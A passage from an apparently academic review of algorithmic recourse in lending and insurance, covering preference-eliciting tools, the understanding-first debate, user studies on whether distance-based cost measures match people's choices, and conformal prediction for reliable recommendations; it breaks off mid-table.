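The argument fails once the answers have other consequences. Yetukuri and colleagues suggest that governments or other third parties could help people whose limits leave them without a plan, and they acknowledge that this would reward exaggeration. An applicant might also worry that a lender who learns she can't increase her income will hold it against her. Even if unfounded, that worry gives her a reason to hide the limit. She may also be reluctant to reveal private facts. Yetukuri and colleagues leave the problem of truthful reporting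 to future research.

Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than lies. The GAM Coach participants who kept revising their answers had no reason to deceive anyone. If an applicant marks a change as impossible when it is only unpleasant, she could rule out her only plan. This is a reason to prefer tools that let people change their answers after seeing the results.

### What the questions leave out

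All these methods help a person compare changes with one another, but none asks what an outcome is worth to her:

| Method | What people can tell it | How it treats the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GAM Coach | Ranges, difficulties, number of changes | The user can set a target, but not say what reaching it is worth |
| UP-AR | Shares of effort, ranges, rankings | Always approval |
| The tool of Koh and colleagues | Limits, priorities | Always approval |
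| PEAR | Choices between plans | Every plan leads to the same outcome |
| The method of Yadav and colleagues | Changeable features or a full cost function, both optional | Always the one desired class |
| iCARMA | Limits, rankings, scores | Always the favourable decision |

GAM Coach and UP-AR account for how hard changes are relative to each other, but not for how hard they are overall. Suppose one GAM Coach user rates every change as "very easy" and another rates every change as "very hard". GAM Coach treats the second user's changes as 100 times as hard, but the ratios between them are the same, so both users get the same plans. UP-AR can't record the difference because its shares must add up to 100%, and a ranking can't record it either. This doesn't matter when the target is fixed, because only relative difficulty determines which plan is easiest. But when the outcome is an interest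 rate, how far a person should go depends on overall difficulty. The user who finds everything easy should probably aim for a much lower rate than the user who finds everything hard.

People sometimes express preferences about outcomes, because the loan terms are among the features. GAM Coach users chose plans that changed the loan amount more often than anything else. One participant said a reduced amount was close to what they needed, and another refused to go more than 30% lower. Like the standard problem, the tool counts accepting a smaller loan as effort. Users couldn't express a preference about the interest rate in this way, because a borrower can't simply enter a lower one.

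The simplest question to add is the highest rate the borrower would accept, which GAM Coach could immediately use as its target. But the answer depends on how much she has to do to get approved. Take the borrower who values having $10,000 for three years at $2,500 and avoiding each unit of effort at $500. If approval took no effort, she would accept a rate of up to about 15%, at which she would pay $2,480 in interest. If she first had to repay $8,000 of debt, which takes two units of effort, she would accept no more than about 9.3%. She could give either answer if the question didn't specify the effort.

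Asking what each percentage point is worth sounds harder, but the lender already knows part of the answer. On this loan, a point costs the borrower about $174 in interest. What the lender doesn't know is how many dollars would make a unit of effort worthwhile for her, and a choice between two plans can help to find out. Call this amount e. The raise leads to $3,015 in interest and takes one unit of effort, while repaying debt leads to $1,448 and takes two. She should prefer to repay the debt if

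1,448 + 2e < 3,015 + e

which means that e is less than $1,567. A second question, whether she would rather have no loan at all, shows whether the better plan is good enough. These two questions are enough to give the right advice to all four of the applicants whose different valuations led to different conclusions, and none of them would have to state a number.

PEAR's loop could handle such questions with a small change: adding the interest to the cost of each plan. It would need more rounds, because one choice can have two explanations. If she picks the raise, she may care little about the rate, or she may find repaying debt harder than the system assumed. Comparing plans that lead to the same rate, as PEAR does now, would help separate these explanations. None of the user studies above tried anything like this, so there is no evidence yet on how well people would answer.

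Getting truthful answers would also become harder. If a lender sets prices individually and learns that a borrower would accept a 15% rate, it has little reason to show her how to get 9%, so she has a reason to name a lower figure. One protection is to keep her answers on her own computer. GAM Coach already runs entirely in the user's browser, but this requires the lender to send her the model.

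## The case for giving people understanding instead of a plan

Asking a borrower about her limits and preferences leads to a better plan, but a system still writes it for her. She could instead learn how the model reached its decision and make her own plan. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Explanation Hacking* that this is ethically preferable. They call their position "understanding-first", in contrast to the "recourse-first" view that feasible advice is the best explanation a person can get.

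Their main example is a bank refusing a loan to a 65-year-old. Two counterfactual explanations are true. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Age counted most in the decision, and the change in age is also closest to the model's decision boundary. A recourse method would discard the change in age, because nobody can get younger, and recommend the change in debt and income. The applicant would then have a plan but wouldn't know the main reason for the refusal.

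Barocas and colleagues had already warned that advice can leave out an immutable characteristic. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh go further and conclude that people should always receive an explanation aimed at understanding, with advice as an optional extra. They would call this advice a recommendation, as Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) proposed in *From Explanation to Recommendation*.

The argument depends on defining understanding as being able to answer what-if questions about something and grasping what it mainly depends on. The moon's gravity slightly affects a falling apple, but someone who knew only about the moon wouldn't understand why apples fall. Likewise, the change in debt and income would affect the decision, but it isn't what the decision mainly depends on. Under this definition, an explanation may also describe an impossible change. If the model uses age, "had you been ten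 years younger" is a fair thing to tell someone, although every method that respects hard constraints would rule it out.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh offer no method for finding the main reason, but they suggest looking for features that matter across many people's explanations. They also concede that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool. Some decisions may not have a single main reason. The applicant in the first example could have got her loan with $5,000 more income or $8,000 less debt, and neither her income nor her debt is clearly the main reason for the refusal. To understand the refusal, she would need to know the lender's rule.

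### What advice can leave out

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh first object that recourse shifts responsibility onto the decision subject. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer broke regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed fountains there instead. The tenants could follow this advice in their next apartment, but it would distract them from a claim against the landlord. Similarly, advising someone to pay off debt takes the bank's rule as given, while an explanation that mentions age might prompt a legal challenge.

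The comparison works because the developer broke the rules. If an applicant has defaulted on three loans, advice about repayment doesn't deflect responsibility, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that responsibility sometimes lies with the decision subject. They argue that recourse methods assume the model is fair and reliable, and that too many models have turned out to be neither.

Advice can also imply a judgement about how to live. A recommendation to cut non-essential spending may treat church donations and family gatherings as non-essential.

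The chapter takes its title from the objection that whoever picks a counterfactual explanation can keep looking until one suits their purpose. A complex model can have thousands of true counterfactuals for one refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this search with p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. A company could search for explanations that hide bias, or give different people conflicting explanations. As a safeguard, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to register their assumptions and selection rules in advance and stick to them, even if the result doesn't match what the person hoped to hear.

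The analogy is only partly convincing. A p-hacked finding is often false, whereas every valid counterfactual is true of the model. A borrower who wants a plan needs only one that works for her, so searching until she finds it does her no harm. But a lender can do harm by presenting the plan it picked as the reason for its decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh largely accept this distinction, since they acknowledge that exploring a model may help people find advice.

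### The autonomy paradox

A lender that wants to give good advice faces a further problem, which Barocas and colleagues call the autonomy paradox. The advice is meant to help a person run her own life, but the lender shows her only a few features, so it must decide which would be useful to her. If it knows little about her, it is guessing what is good for her, which is paternalistic. If it tries to learn more, perhaps from social media, it invades her privacy, which is itself part of autonomy. Such monitoring could also change how she lives, because people who know that lenders look at their friendships have a reason to hide or alter them.

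The questionnaires and choice tasks described above ease the problem because borrowers decide what to reveal. Barocas and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who finds a complete model overwhelming may gladly give up some privacy for tailored advice. People tell lawyers private facts and leave decisions to them, and few regard this as a loss of autonomy. But lawyers, unlike lenders, have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions.

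An explanation meant to help the borrower understand the decision avoids much of the paradox, because she applies the information to her own life. The lender still has to leave things out, but it can choose what to include based on what mattered in the model, without knowing anything about her family or health.

### An experiment with students' course plans

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) ran three online experiments to test whether people plan better with this kind of information. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whom a company had refused an internship. Each student's résumé showed four skills, rated from zero to five stars, and a model accepted or refused students based on a weighted sum of the four ratings. The counsellor read an explanation of the refusal, then chose up to four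 courses, each worth one star, from a three-semester timetable.

The students were struggling to pay their rent, so a good plan had to succeed and also finish early. Participants earned a bonus of five cents for a successful two-semester plan and one cent for a three-semester plan. The explanations took no account of the timetable, which stands for everything in a person's life that a lender doesn't know. Upadhyay and colleagues compared four forms of explanation:

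- a counterfactual, showing star ratings that would have got the student accepted
- a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most
- a bar chart of how much each skill mattered
- two counterfactuals side by side

Some timetables fitted the explanations, so a student could follow the counterfactual in two semesters. With others, following it took three, although one of the seven successful course combinations still took only two. Each participant used both forms that their experiment compared. The averages below count only successful plans, all of which took two or three semesters.

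| Experiment | Explanation | Plans that succeeded | Semesters when timetable fitted | Semesters when it conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 people) | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 (100 people) | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 (102 people) | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
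| 3 | Ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

In the first experiment, the ranked list led to success about as often as the counterfactual did. When the timetable conflicted, roughly half the successful plans based on the list took two semesters, compared with one in ten of those based on the counterfactual. The participants' comments suggest this was because most people with a counterfactual copied it, while those with a list who saw that the top skill wasn't available early often moved on to the next one. The bar chart was more informative than the list but didn't help, apparently because it encouraged people to pursue the top skill.

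The ranked list worked, but in each experiment about three quarters of people preferred the other form. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure satisfaction, including the user studies of preference tools.

The third experiment is less favourable to the list. Giving people two counterfactuals raised the success rate by almost 16 points, and a student whose second application fails may be worse off than one who waits a semester. Upadhyay and colleagues give more weight to speed, but a different weighting could reverse the conclusion. When the timetable in the same experiment fitted only one of the two counterfactuals, people given both succeeded more often and finished sooner, in 2.13 semesters against 2.34. A choice of counterfactuals seems to work well as long as at least one suits the person.

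Upadhyay and colleagues built the conflicts into the timetables, so their results show that a counterfactual can mislead people, but not how often this happens. Their model, a weighted sum of four skills, is also about as easy to understand as a model can be. Their list ranked skills by weight in the model, whereas the principal reasons that US lenders give usually concern the applicant's own shortfalls.

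### Understanding a rule and objecting to it

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also expect understanding to help people challenge bad decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested something close to this for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. They asked 8,860 adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge each of five decisions by an algorithm, three of which were wrong. Each person was randomly assigned one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used. The second showed only the features it had used, with the importance and direction of each one's effect. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

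| Share of participants who... | Available data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| challenged a refusal that relied too much on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| challenged a refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| identified the most important feature | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

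In the second row, the algorithm had refused an applicant without considering their £280,000 income. People who saw the exact rule were the least likely to object, even though they were better than the first group at identifying what mattered to the algorithm and felt more confident. All four groups judged the correct decisions about equally well, so the first group wasn't just challenging every decision. In the remaining case, the algorithm had used wrong data about the applicant, and over 90% of every group noticed.

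Belton and colleagues hypothesise that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. The cases came from their own simplified algorithm, but the experiment was large and randomised, and the differences were substantial. The results are evidence against assuming that people who know how a model works will be better at contesting its decisions. No group received a counterfactual, so the results don't support recourse either.

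### The defence of recourse

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want to give recourse lower priority, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) defend it on moral grounds in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*. They argue that some goods are valuable because they would still provide benefits if circumstances changed. A friend, for example, is kind to you today and would also stand by you if things went badly. Recourse, in their view, is the same kind of good, because a person who has it can get one harmful decision reversed and can also count on being able to reverse others.

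This matters because a person's plans depend on one another. Someone might need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family, so being refused the loan can disrupt all of these plans. People with little money are especially vulnerable to such setbacks. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve survey in which 46% of American adults couldn't cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. For readers who base ethics on dignity rather than consequences, they add that dignity involves choosing goals and directing one's own life, and that recourse helps people do both.

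Sullivan and Kasirzadeh agree that planning is valuable but deny that it requires recourse. The 65-year-old who learns that age was decisive can stop applying to that bank and make other arrangements. But ruling out one option doesn't tell them which others would work, and as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out, a person can't plan for a goal without knowing some means of reaching it. In the third course experiment, for example, people given ranked lists knew which skills mattered most but not how many stars were enough, and more than a quarter of their plans failed.

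Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also anticipate the worry about blame. They want every recommendation to include a notice that people can appeal if the lender's data about them is wrong. If even the easiest plan is too burdensome, they think people should be told that recourse doesn't seem feasible. Counting such cases could expose problems that no individual can fix. They add that privileged people already have recourse, such as hiring a lawyer over a parking ticket or calling in a favour to get a job, and they want it distributed more fairly.

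These measures would not help the 65-year-old, whose data is correct and who might manage the recommended plan. The bank would also have to disclose the role of age. Since Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't object to advice that comes with an explanation, the two sides could agree to give both.

### When the outcome is a price

Understanding is more useful when the decision is a number, such as an interest rate, than when it is yes or no. A borrower who only needs a loan approved has little practical need to know more once she has one plan that suits her. If she wants a lower interest rate, she also has to choose which rate to aim for, and knowing how the changes she could make would affect the rate lets her choose.

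Take the lender that counts savings five times as heavily as salary. The applicant, who earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, needs another $5,000 in savings to get a loan at 12%. Each $1,000 she saves after that lowers the rate by half a point, which cuts the interest on a three-year loan of $10,000 by about $85. She can decide each time whether $85 is worth the effort of saving another $1,000, and stop when it isn't. She doesn't have to set a target in advance, or tell the lender how much she values the loan or how hard she finds it to save.

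Giving people understanding is easy when the rule fits in a sentence. It is harder with the earlier model, whose rate stays at 11% while debt falls from $14,000 to $6,000. "Less debt means a lower rate" is a fair summary of that model, but a borrower who relied on it could repay $7,000 without lowering her rate. She needs the whole curve showing how her rate changes with debt. If four features with ten levels each affect the rate independently, she needs four curves with 40 values in total. If they all interact, she needs 10,000 values, one for each combination.

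Some borrowers would also misread the result. In another online experiment, the FCA found that people poorly understood the annual percentage rate, a standard measure of the cost of credit, and how the length of a loan affects its total cost. Many assumed that a lower rate meant a lower total cost, but a $10,000 loan at 8% over five years costs about $2,170 in interest, more than the $1,448 it would cost at 9% over three years.

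### What fuller disclosure gives away

Interactive tools could spare people the reading. Barocas and colleagues mention a simulator from Credit Karma, a personal finance company, that lets people try out changes and see the effect on their credit score. But if people can explore freely, someone could reconstruct the model, as they could from a long menu of plans. Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about trade secrets or manipulation to refuse to offer such tools.

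For a simple model, a few counterfactuals can be enough to reveal the whole approval rule. Suppose the lender in the savings example tells the applicant that she would qualify with either $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more savings. If she knows that the rule is a weighted sum, she can work out from these two counterfactuals that a dollar of savings counts as much as five dollars of salary, and that the cutoff is $225,000.

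Someone can work out a lender's model faster from prices than from approvals. A refusal shows only that an applicant fell short, while a quoted rate also shows by how much. If the rate is a weighted sum of ten features plus a constant, eleven suitably varied quotes are enough to recover the formula exactly. Lenders would therefore lose the most secrecy by helping borrowers understand pricing, which is also where understanding helps borrowers most.

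The value of protecting that secrecy depends partly on what people do with the information. The lender may gain if applicants pay off debts, but not if they borrow savings from a relative just to pass. Upadhyay and colleagues kept their explanations within limits that a company might accept, and even the best of these explanations left people well short of ideal plans when the timetable conflicted. They suggest that policy may be the way to address those limits, rather than better explanation design.

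## Do the standard cost measures match what people would choose?

The standard formulas measure how far a plan moves a person's features and treat that distance as the effort. If people do find plans with shorter distances easier, a lender can calculate effort from its own records and recommend the shortest plan without asking applicants anything.

Researchers have mostly assumed, without checking, that the standard cost measures match what people would choose. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review in which only 21% of studies tested a specific counterfactual method on users, and only 7% used people to compare methods. Ahmed and colleagues still measure cost as straight-line distance in their comparison of 27 methods.

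### How spread becomes cost

The usual formula divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) in the training data:

cost(x, x′) = Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / MADᵢ

Suppose five past applicants earned $30,000, $36,000, $40,000, $46,000 and $60,000. The median is $40,000. The five incomes are $10,000, $4,000, $0, $6,000 and $20,000 away from it, and the median of those distances is $6,000. A $6,000 raise therefore counts as one unit of cost.

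Some researchers divide by the range instead, which is riskier because one extreme value can change it a lot. If the top earner made $1 million rather than $60,000, the MAD would still be $6,000, but the range would grow from $30,000 to $970,000. The cost of a $6,000 raise would then fall from 0.2 to 0.006 for all the other customers, though the raise would be no easier for them to get.

The MAD avoids that problem but still measures how customers differ from one another, which isn't the same as how hard it is for one of them to change. This is why, in the example from Barocas and colleagues, one lender's data can equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000. Suppose an applicant could get approved by either lender with one more year in her job or with $7,000 more income:

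| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| MAD of income | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| MAD of years in job | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of one more year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of $7,000 more income | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Recommendation | Wait a year | Get the raise |

The applicant is the same in both columns, and both lenders would approve her on the same terms. The only difference is that the second lender's customers have more varied incomes. Measuring changes in percentiles doesn't solve this, because her percentile also depends on who else applied.

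A feature's spread is an unreliable guide to how hard it is to change. A feature that hardly varies may be one that people can't easily change, but ages vary widely and nobody can choose theirs. A wide spread of incomes could mean that people often get large raises, or that incomes differ between customers but mostly stay the same.

So the conversion rate is arbitrary. It might still work well enough in practice if people generally prefer small changes, which researchers can test.

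### Would people carry out the shorter plan?

In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income, and gave 16 details about their home, work, education and skills. Two weeks later, each received a rejection and five plans based on other people's profiles. One plan changed as few features as possible, one had the smallest total distance from the participant's profile, and the researchers picked the other three at random.

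Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable each plan was as an explanation for the rejection and how willing they would be to carry it out to get the loan. After removing plans that participants considered impossible, Tominaga and colleagues had 1,738 evaluations. They found no relation between a plan's distance and how reasonable participants found it as an explanation. Willingness to act was highest at the shortest distances, fell as distance increased, and then levelled off.

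The result on explanations is partly due to the study's set-up. The imaginary lender refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, so every participant needed a third more income. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the plans, because otherwise every plan would have recommended raising it. They based each plan on someone who earned enough, and showed only the other differences between that person and the participant. One participant was told that the difference between rejection and approval was two more hours of telework a day. The participant commented "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest rating, which was sensible because telework had nothing to do with the rejection.

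The result on willingness is more useful because it supports the standard method among the shortest plans, where the method operates. It matters less that willingness levels off among longer plans. Some of the longest plans changed more than ten features, and someone who has already ruled out such a plan can't become much less willing to follow a longer one.

But a downward slope on average doesn't show that the formula picks correctly between two short plans. Tominaga and colleagues divided each change by the feature's range, which made some odd pairs of changes equivalent. Working two more hours a day, giving up a side job, and moving from under a year with an employer to one to three years each counted as 0.20. Going from a junior college to a university education counted as 0.40, only twice as much as working two more hours a day. In their statistical model, individual differences also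 explained part of the ratings, and a formula with the same weights for everybody can't capture those differences.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted this experiment for 14 language models, which rated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants in German credit data. All 14 tended to give longer plans lower willingness ratings, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.76 (at 1, willingness would always fall as distance increased). The paper treats a high correlation as agreement with people. But distance stopped affecting the responses of Tominaga and colleagues' participants after a certain point, so a perfect correlation wouldn't match them. The models also don't have to carry out the plans, and their ratings would be evidence about people only if someone had asked people about the same plans.

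### Choosing between two plans

In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 people recruited online chose between plans instead of rating them. Each person saw 20 rejected loan applications, with two plans for each. The researchers selected pairs of plans that two cost measures ranked differently. One measure was ordinary distance, with each change divided by the feature's range. The other multiplied each change by a weight the researchers chose to reflect its difficulty.

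Participants picked the plan with the smaller ordinary distance, which treats all features alike, 63.81% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues present this as a poor result for distance, but their own weights predicted the choices less well. The figure also doesn't show how often distance would predict everyday choices, because every pair matched the plan with the smaller distance against one that did better on a rival measure.

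The participants' comments suggest why the weights failed. One would rather move from a private-sector job to a government job than borrow less, which the weights didn't predict. Two others ranked the five features by how they felt about changing them and put the loan amount at opposite ends of their rankings.

The main study therefore gave each person their own weights. Forty-one people, recruited mostly through a US university and personal contacts, completed two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they made 25 choices between plans. Choudhury and colleagues used these choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. Rawal and Lakkaraju had proposed the estimation method in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) and tested it only in simulation. If someone keeps avoiding plans that change a feature, the method gives that feature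 a high cost. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, whose formula for a choice between two plans has the same form as the one in PEAR, the earlier system that learns costs from choices.

In the second interview, participants saw up to 15 new pairs of plans that ordinary distance and their personal weights ranked differently. On average, they chose the plan their weights ranked higher 80.2% of the time. Fourteen of the 41 did so over 90% of the time, and only two did so less than half the time.

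This is the best evidence that a single formula for everyone misses something. How much it misses depends on how often the two measures disagree, and a study made up entirely of disagreements can't reveal that. Suppose people follow the measures 90% of the time when both favour the same plan, and follow their personal weights 80% of the time otherwise:

| Share of pairs on which the measures disagree | Choices that ordinary distance predicts | Choices that personal weights predict |
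|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 89% |
| 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50% | 55% | 85% |

In the first row, 25 questions per applicant buy very little. In the last row, ordinary distance is barely better than a coin toss.

Choudhury and colleagues also looked for the limits of what participants would accept. When a participant chose a plan, the interviewer made it more demanding step by step, for example by raising the required income from $5,500 to $6,000 and then $6,500, until the participant switched to the other plan or rejected both. Every feature had a limit. One participant ruled out income increases above 20% because they would require a new job. Another wouldn't aim for a credit score above 780 because that would take years of on-time payments. Repeatedly raising the demand more or less invites people to stop somewhere, so the exact limits may not be reliable. But the participants' reasons are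 convincing, and they conflict with the standard formula, which treats the tenth extra $1,000 of income as exactly as hard to earn as the first.

Limits could also help explain why willingness levelled off in the car loan study. Once a plan exceeds what a person considers possible, making it longer doesn't change their willingness to follow it.

Choudhury and colleagues combined both findings into a model that first discards plans beyond a person's limits, then picks the remaining plan with the lowest personal cost. It predicted 84.4% of choices. That figure covers only the 32 cases in which both plans were within the person's limits, so it tests the cost weights but not the limits. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be 70% or 90%. The cases also came from the study that inspired the model, as the researchers acknowledge.

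If 25 questions are too many, other sources could supply the comparisons. In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) scored popular cost functions on four metrics that check whether a function meets the minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only when language models labelled more comparisons in place of people. A function can meet these requirements and still predict choices badly. Unless the language model has information about the applicant, its labels can describe only what people in general find difficult, but the 80% result depended on differences between people.

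### Judging an explanation is a different task

The car loan study found that distance was related to people's willingness to act but not to whether they accepted the explanation. Later work on explanation quality also found little support for distance. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactual explanations on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. They compared the ratings with seven automated metrics, including distance and the number of changed features.

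Across all 85 explanations, the trust score was the only metric that correlated significantly with the average rating, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed case lies to examples of its new class than to examples of any other. The correlations for the other six metrics were all below 0.1 in absolute value. Combining metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average.

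The results for individual datasets conflict. For explanations of whether a mushroom is poisonous, distance and the number of changes correlated negatively with several ratings. For explanations of obesity levels, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease there was no clear pattern. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But the direction of these preferences is uncertain, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no" on their scale, and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't, a negative correlation means that people preferred the larger changes, though the datasets would still differ.

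The study shows that a short distance is not enough to establish that people will find an explanation good. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, it could reliably detect only large effects. It also can't show whether distance reflects effort, because nobody has to carry out the changes that an explanation describes for a mushroom.

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested how well 252 people understood explanations of rejected loan applications. Some people saw a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854, and others saw a range, such as $412 to $1,013. An application with every feature within its range was certain to be approved. Participants answered 12 questions, such as whether the model would approve a slightly different application. Those who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for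 those who saw single values.

This was partly because some people themselves judged an application by how close it was to the counterfactual, though a close application can still fail. In the single-value group, 45 of 125 described doing this. In the other group, only 14 of 127 did, while 59 checked whether the values fell within the ranges.

The experiment didn't measure effort, but ranges would make the cost formula matter less. An applicant who knows she can get approved with any income above $40,000 and debt of at most $10,000 can pick the combination that suits her. The lender still has to decide which ranges to show. The applicant in the first example could also get approved with an income of $45,000 and any amount of debt, and one set of ranges can't cover both routes.

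Many participants also wanted to know why the model required a change. The values in the explanations confused 69 of the 252, and some explanations required people to borrow more to get approved. Like the people who doubted that telework mattered, these participants understood what the plan required but not the reason for it.

### What the participants were deciding about

None of these people had to carry out a plan:

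| Study | People | Task | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tominaga and colleagues | 362 | Rate plans for themselves | Approved or rejected |
| Choudhury and colleagues, pilot | 20 | Choose between two plans | Approved or rejected |
| Choudhury and colleagues, main study | 41 | Choose between two plans | Approved or rejected |
| Liedeker and colleagues | 167 | Rate explanations | Two classes, or seven obesity levels |
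| VanNostrand and colleagues | 252 | Answer questions about the model | Approved or rejected |

None of the participants acted on a recommendation; at most, they said whether they would. Tominaga and colleagues at least used each participant's own profile. In the test by Yadav and colleagues, the human judges played simulated users with preference scores supplied by the researchers, so their choices are weak evidence of their own preferences. Ratings can also mislead. In the course-planning experiments, most people preferred a form of explanation that often led to slower plans.

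For yes/no decisions, the evidence suggests that distance is somewhat useful for predicting what people would choose, since they say they are more willing to carry out very short plans than long ones. When two plans are both fairly short, what the person finds difficult predicts their choice much better than distance does. All three studies that compared distance with people's answers scaled features by their range, so the MAD formula hasn't been tested directly.

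There is no evidence on whether the standard cost measures match people's choices about interest rates. The seven obesity levels were the only outcome with more than two values, and participants rated explanations without choosing which level to aim for. Liedeker and colleagues deliberately excluded datasets that predict a number. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny and colleagues define the value of a recommendation as whether the person follows it, multiplied by the benefit if they do. Their recourse test then treats the benefit as constant, which is reasonable only when every plan leads to the same loan.

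This leaves open whether a distance formula can predict how much extra effort someone would accept for a lower rate, and whether the offer of a lower rate would shift the limits on what people are willing to change. For example, someone who wouldn't change jobs just to get approved might do so to save $1,500 in interest.

### An experiment with effort and interest rates

An experiment could settle much of this by offering people pairs of plans that differ in both effort and interest rate. Let e again be the dollar value a person puts on avoiding one unit of effort. If distance measures effort, she should choose the plan with the lower sum of total interest and e times the distance.

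Take the applicant who can get a loan at 18% with a raise or, for one more unit of effort, at 9% by repaying debt. The researcher could keep the first offer fixed and vary the rate on the second:

| Rate after repaying debt | Interest over three years | She should repay the debt if e is below |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $1,448 | $1,567 |
| 12% | $1,957 | $1,058 |
| 15% | $2,480 | $535 |

If she would repay the debt for a 12% loan but not for a 15% loan, a unit of effort is worth between $535 and $1,058 to her.

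The researcher would then repeat the questions with other changes, such as staying longer in a job or shortening the loan. If the formula measures her effort, the answers should give roughly the same value of e each time. If comparing the raise with the debt gives $800, but a comparison involving a longer stay in her job gives $2,500, a unit stands for very different amounts of effort depending on the feature, and the formula is wrong for her.

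The result would show how much lenders need to ask people. If e is about the same for every change and every person, lenders can calculate the best plan from their own data. If e is stable for each person but differs between people, a few questions about effort and money would be enough. If e varies between changes, lenders need personal weights too. The same choices could also test the MAD, the range and percentiles against one another, since only the distance calculation would differ.

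Participants should be about to borrow, and the plans should use their real finances. Some pairs should offer the same rate, so that researchers can compare the results with those of existing studies. Every offer should show the total interest in dollars, because many people misread percentage rates. Choudhury and colleagues' participants made 25 choices in an hour while explaining their reasons, so two sessions would provide enough choices to estimate each person's values from some and then predict the others.

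To measure more than stated preferences, a lender would have to make the offers real. It could pick one of each borrower's choices at random and guarantee the promised rate if the borrower completes the chosen plan by an agreed date. Borrowers would then have a reason to choose carefully, and the lender would learn who follows through. Some would fail for reasons other than a lack of effort, such as an employer refusing a raise, so the researchers would also need to ask borrowers who didn't finish why.

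## Will the promised outcome arrive?

Outside such an experiment, a borrower who acts on her plan has no guarantee of getting the rate she worked for. The lender may change its model before she finishes, or she may complete only part of the plan. She could also get the lower rate without becoming more likely to repay, in which case the lender has charged her too little.

### A lower prediction without a lower loss

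Fernandes Machado and Huang ask whether valid recommendations in insurance are also reliable, meaning that the actual outcome, and not only the model's prediction, is likely to meet the target.

Their first dataset contains 57,832 flood insurance claims from Florida. The model predicts the loss ratio, the damage divided by the insured value. Owners can change three of the model's eleven features: whether the building stands above the expected flood level, what kind of basement it has, and where they keep their belongings. One owner had a predicted loss ratio of 0.46, and the researchers set a target of about 0.41. Moving some belongings upstairs would lower the prediction to 0.31, well below the target. But the model's 80% upper bound after the move is 0.56, so the actual loss could well be higher than the original prediction.

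The upper bound comes from conformal prediction, a technique that uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. It works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random. Fernandes Machado and Huang used 60% for training and 30% for calibration, and kept 10% for testing.
2. Train the model h, and estimate how far its predictions typically miss for each kind of profile. Call this typical miss σ(x).
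3. For every calibration case, divide the actual miss by the typical one: |y − h(x)| / σ(x).
4. Find the value q that 80% of these ratios don't exceed.
5. For a new profile x′, set the upper bound at h(x′) + q · σ(x′).

The owner's bound is 0.25 above her prediction, which could result, for example, from a q of 1.25 multiplied by a typical miss of 0.2. If a new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its ratio is equally likely to take any rank among theirs, so it will be at or below q about 80% of the time, whatever the distribution of losses.

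To make recommendations reliable, Fernandes Machado and Huang require the whole range to meet the target:

h(x′) + q · σ(x′) ≤ target

None of the four plans they report for this owner passes:

| Plan | Predicted loss ratio | Upper bound |
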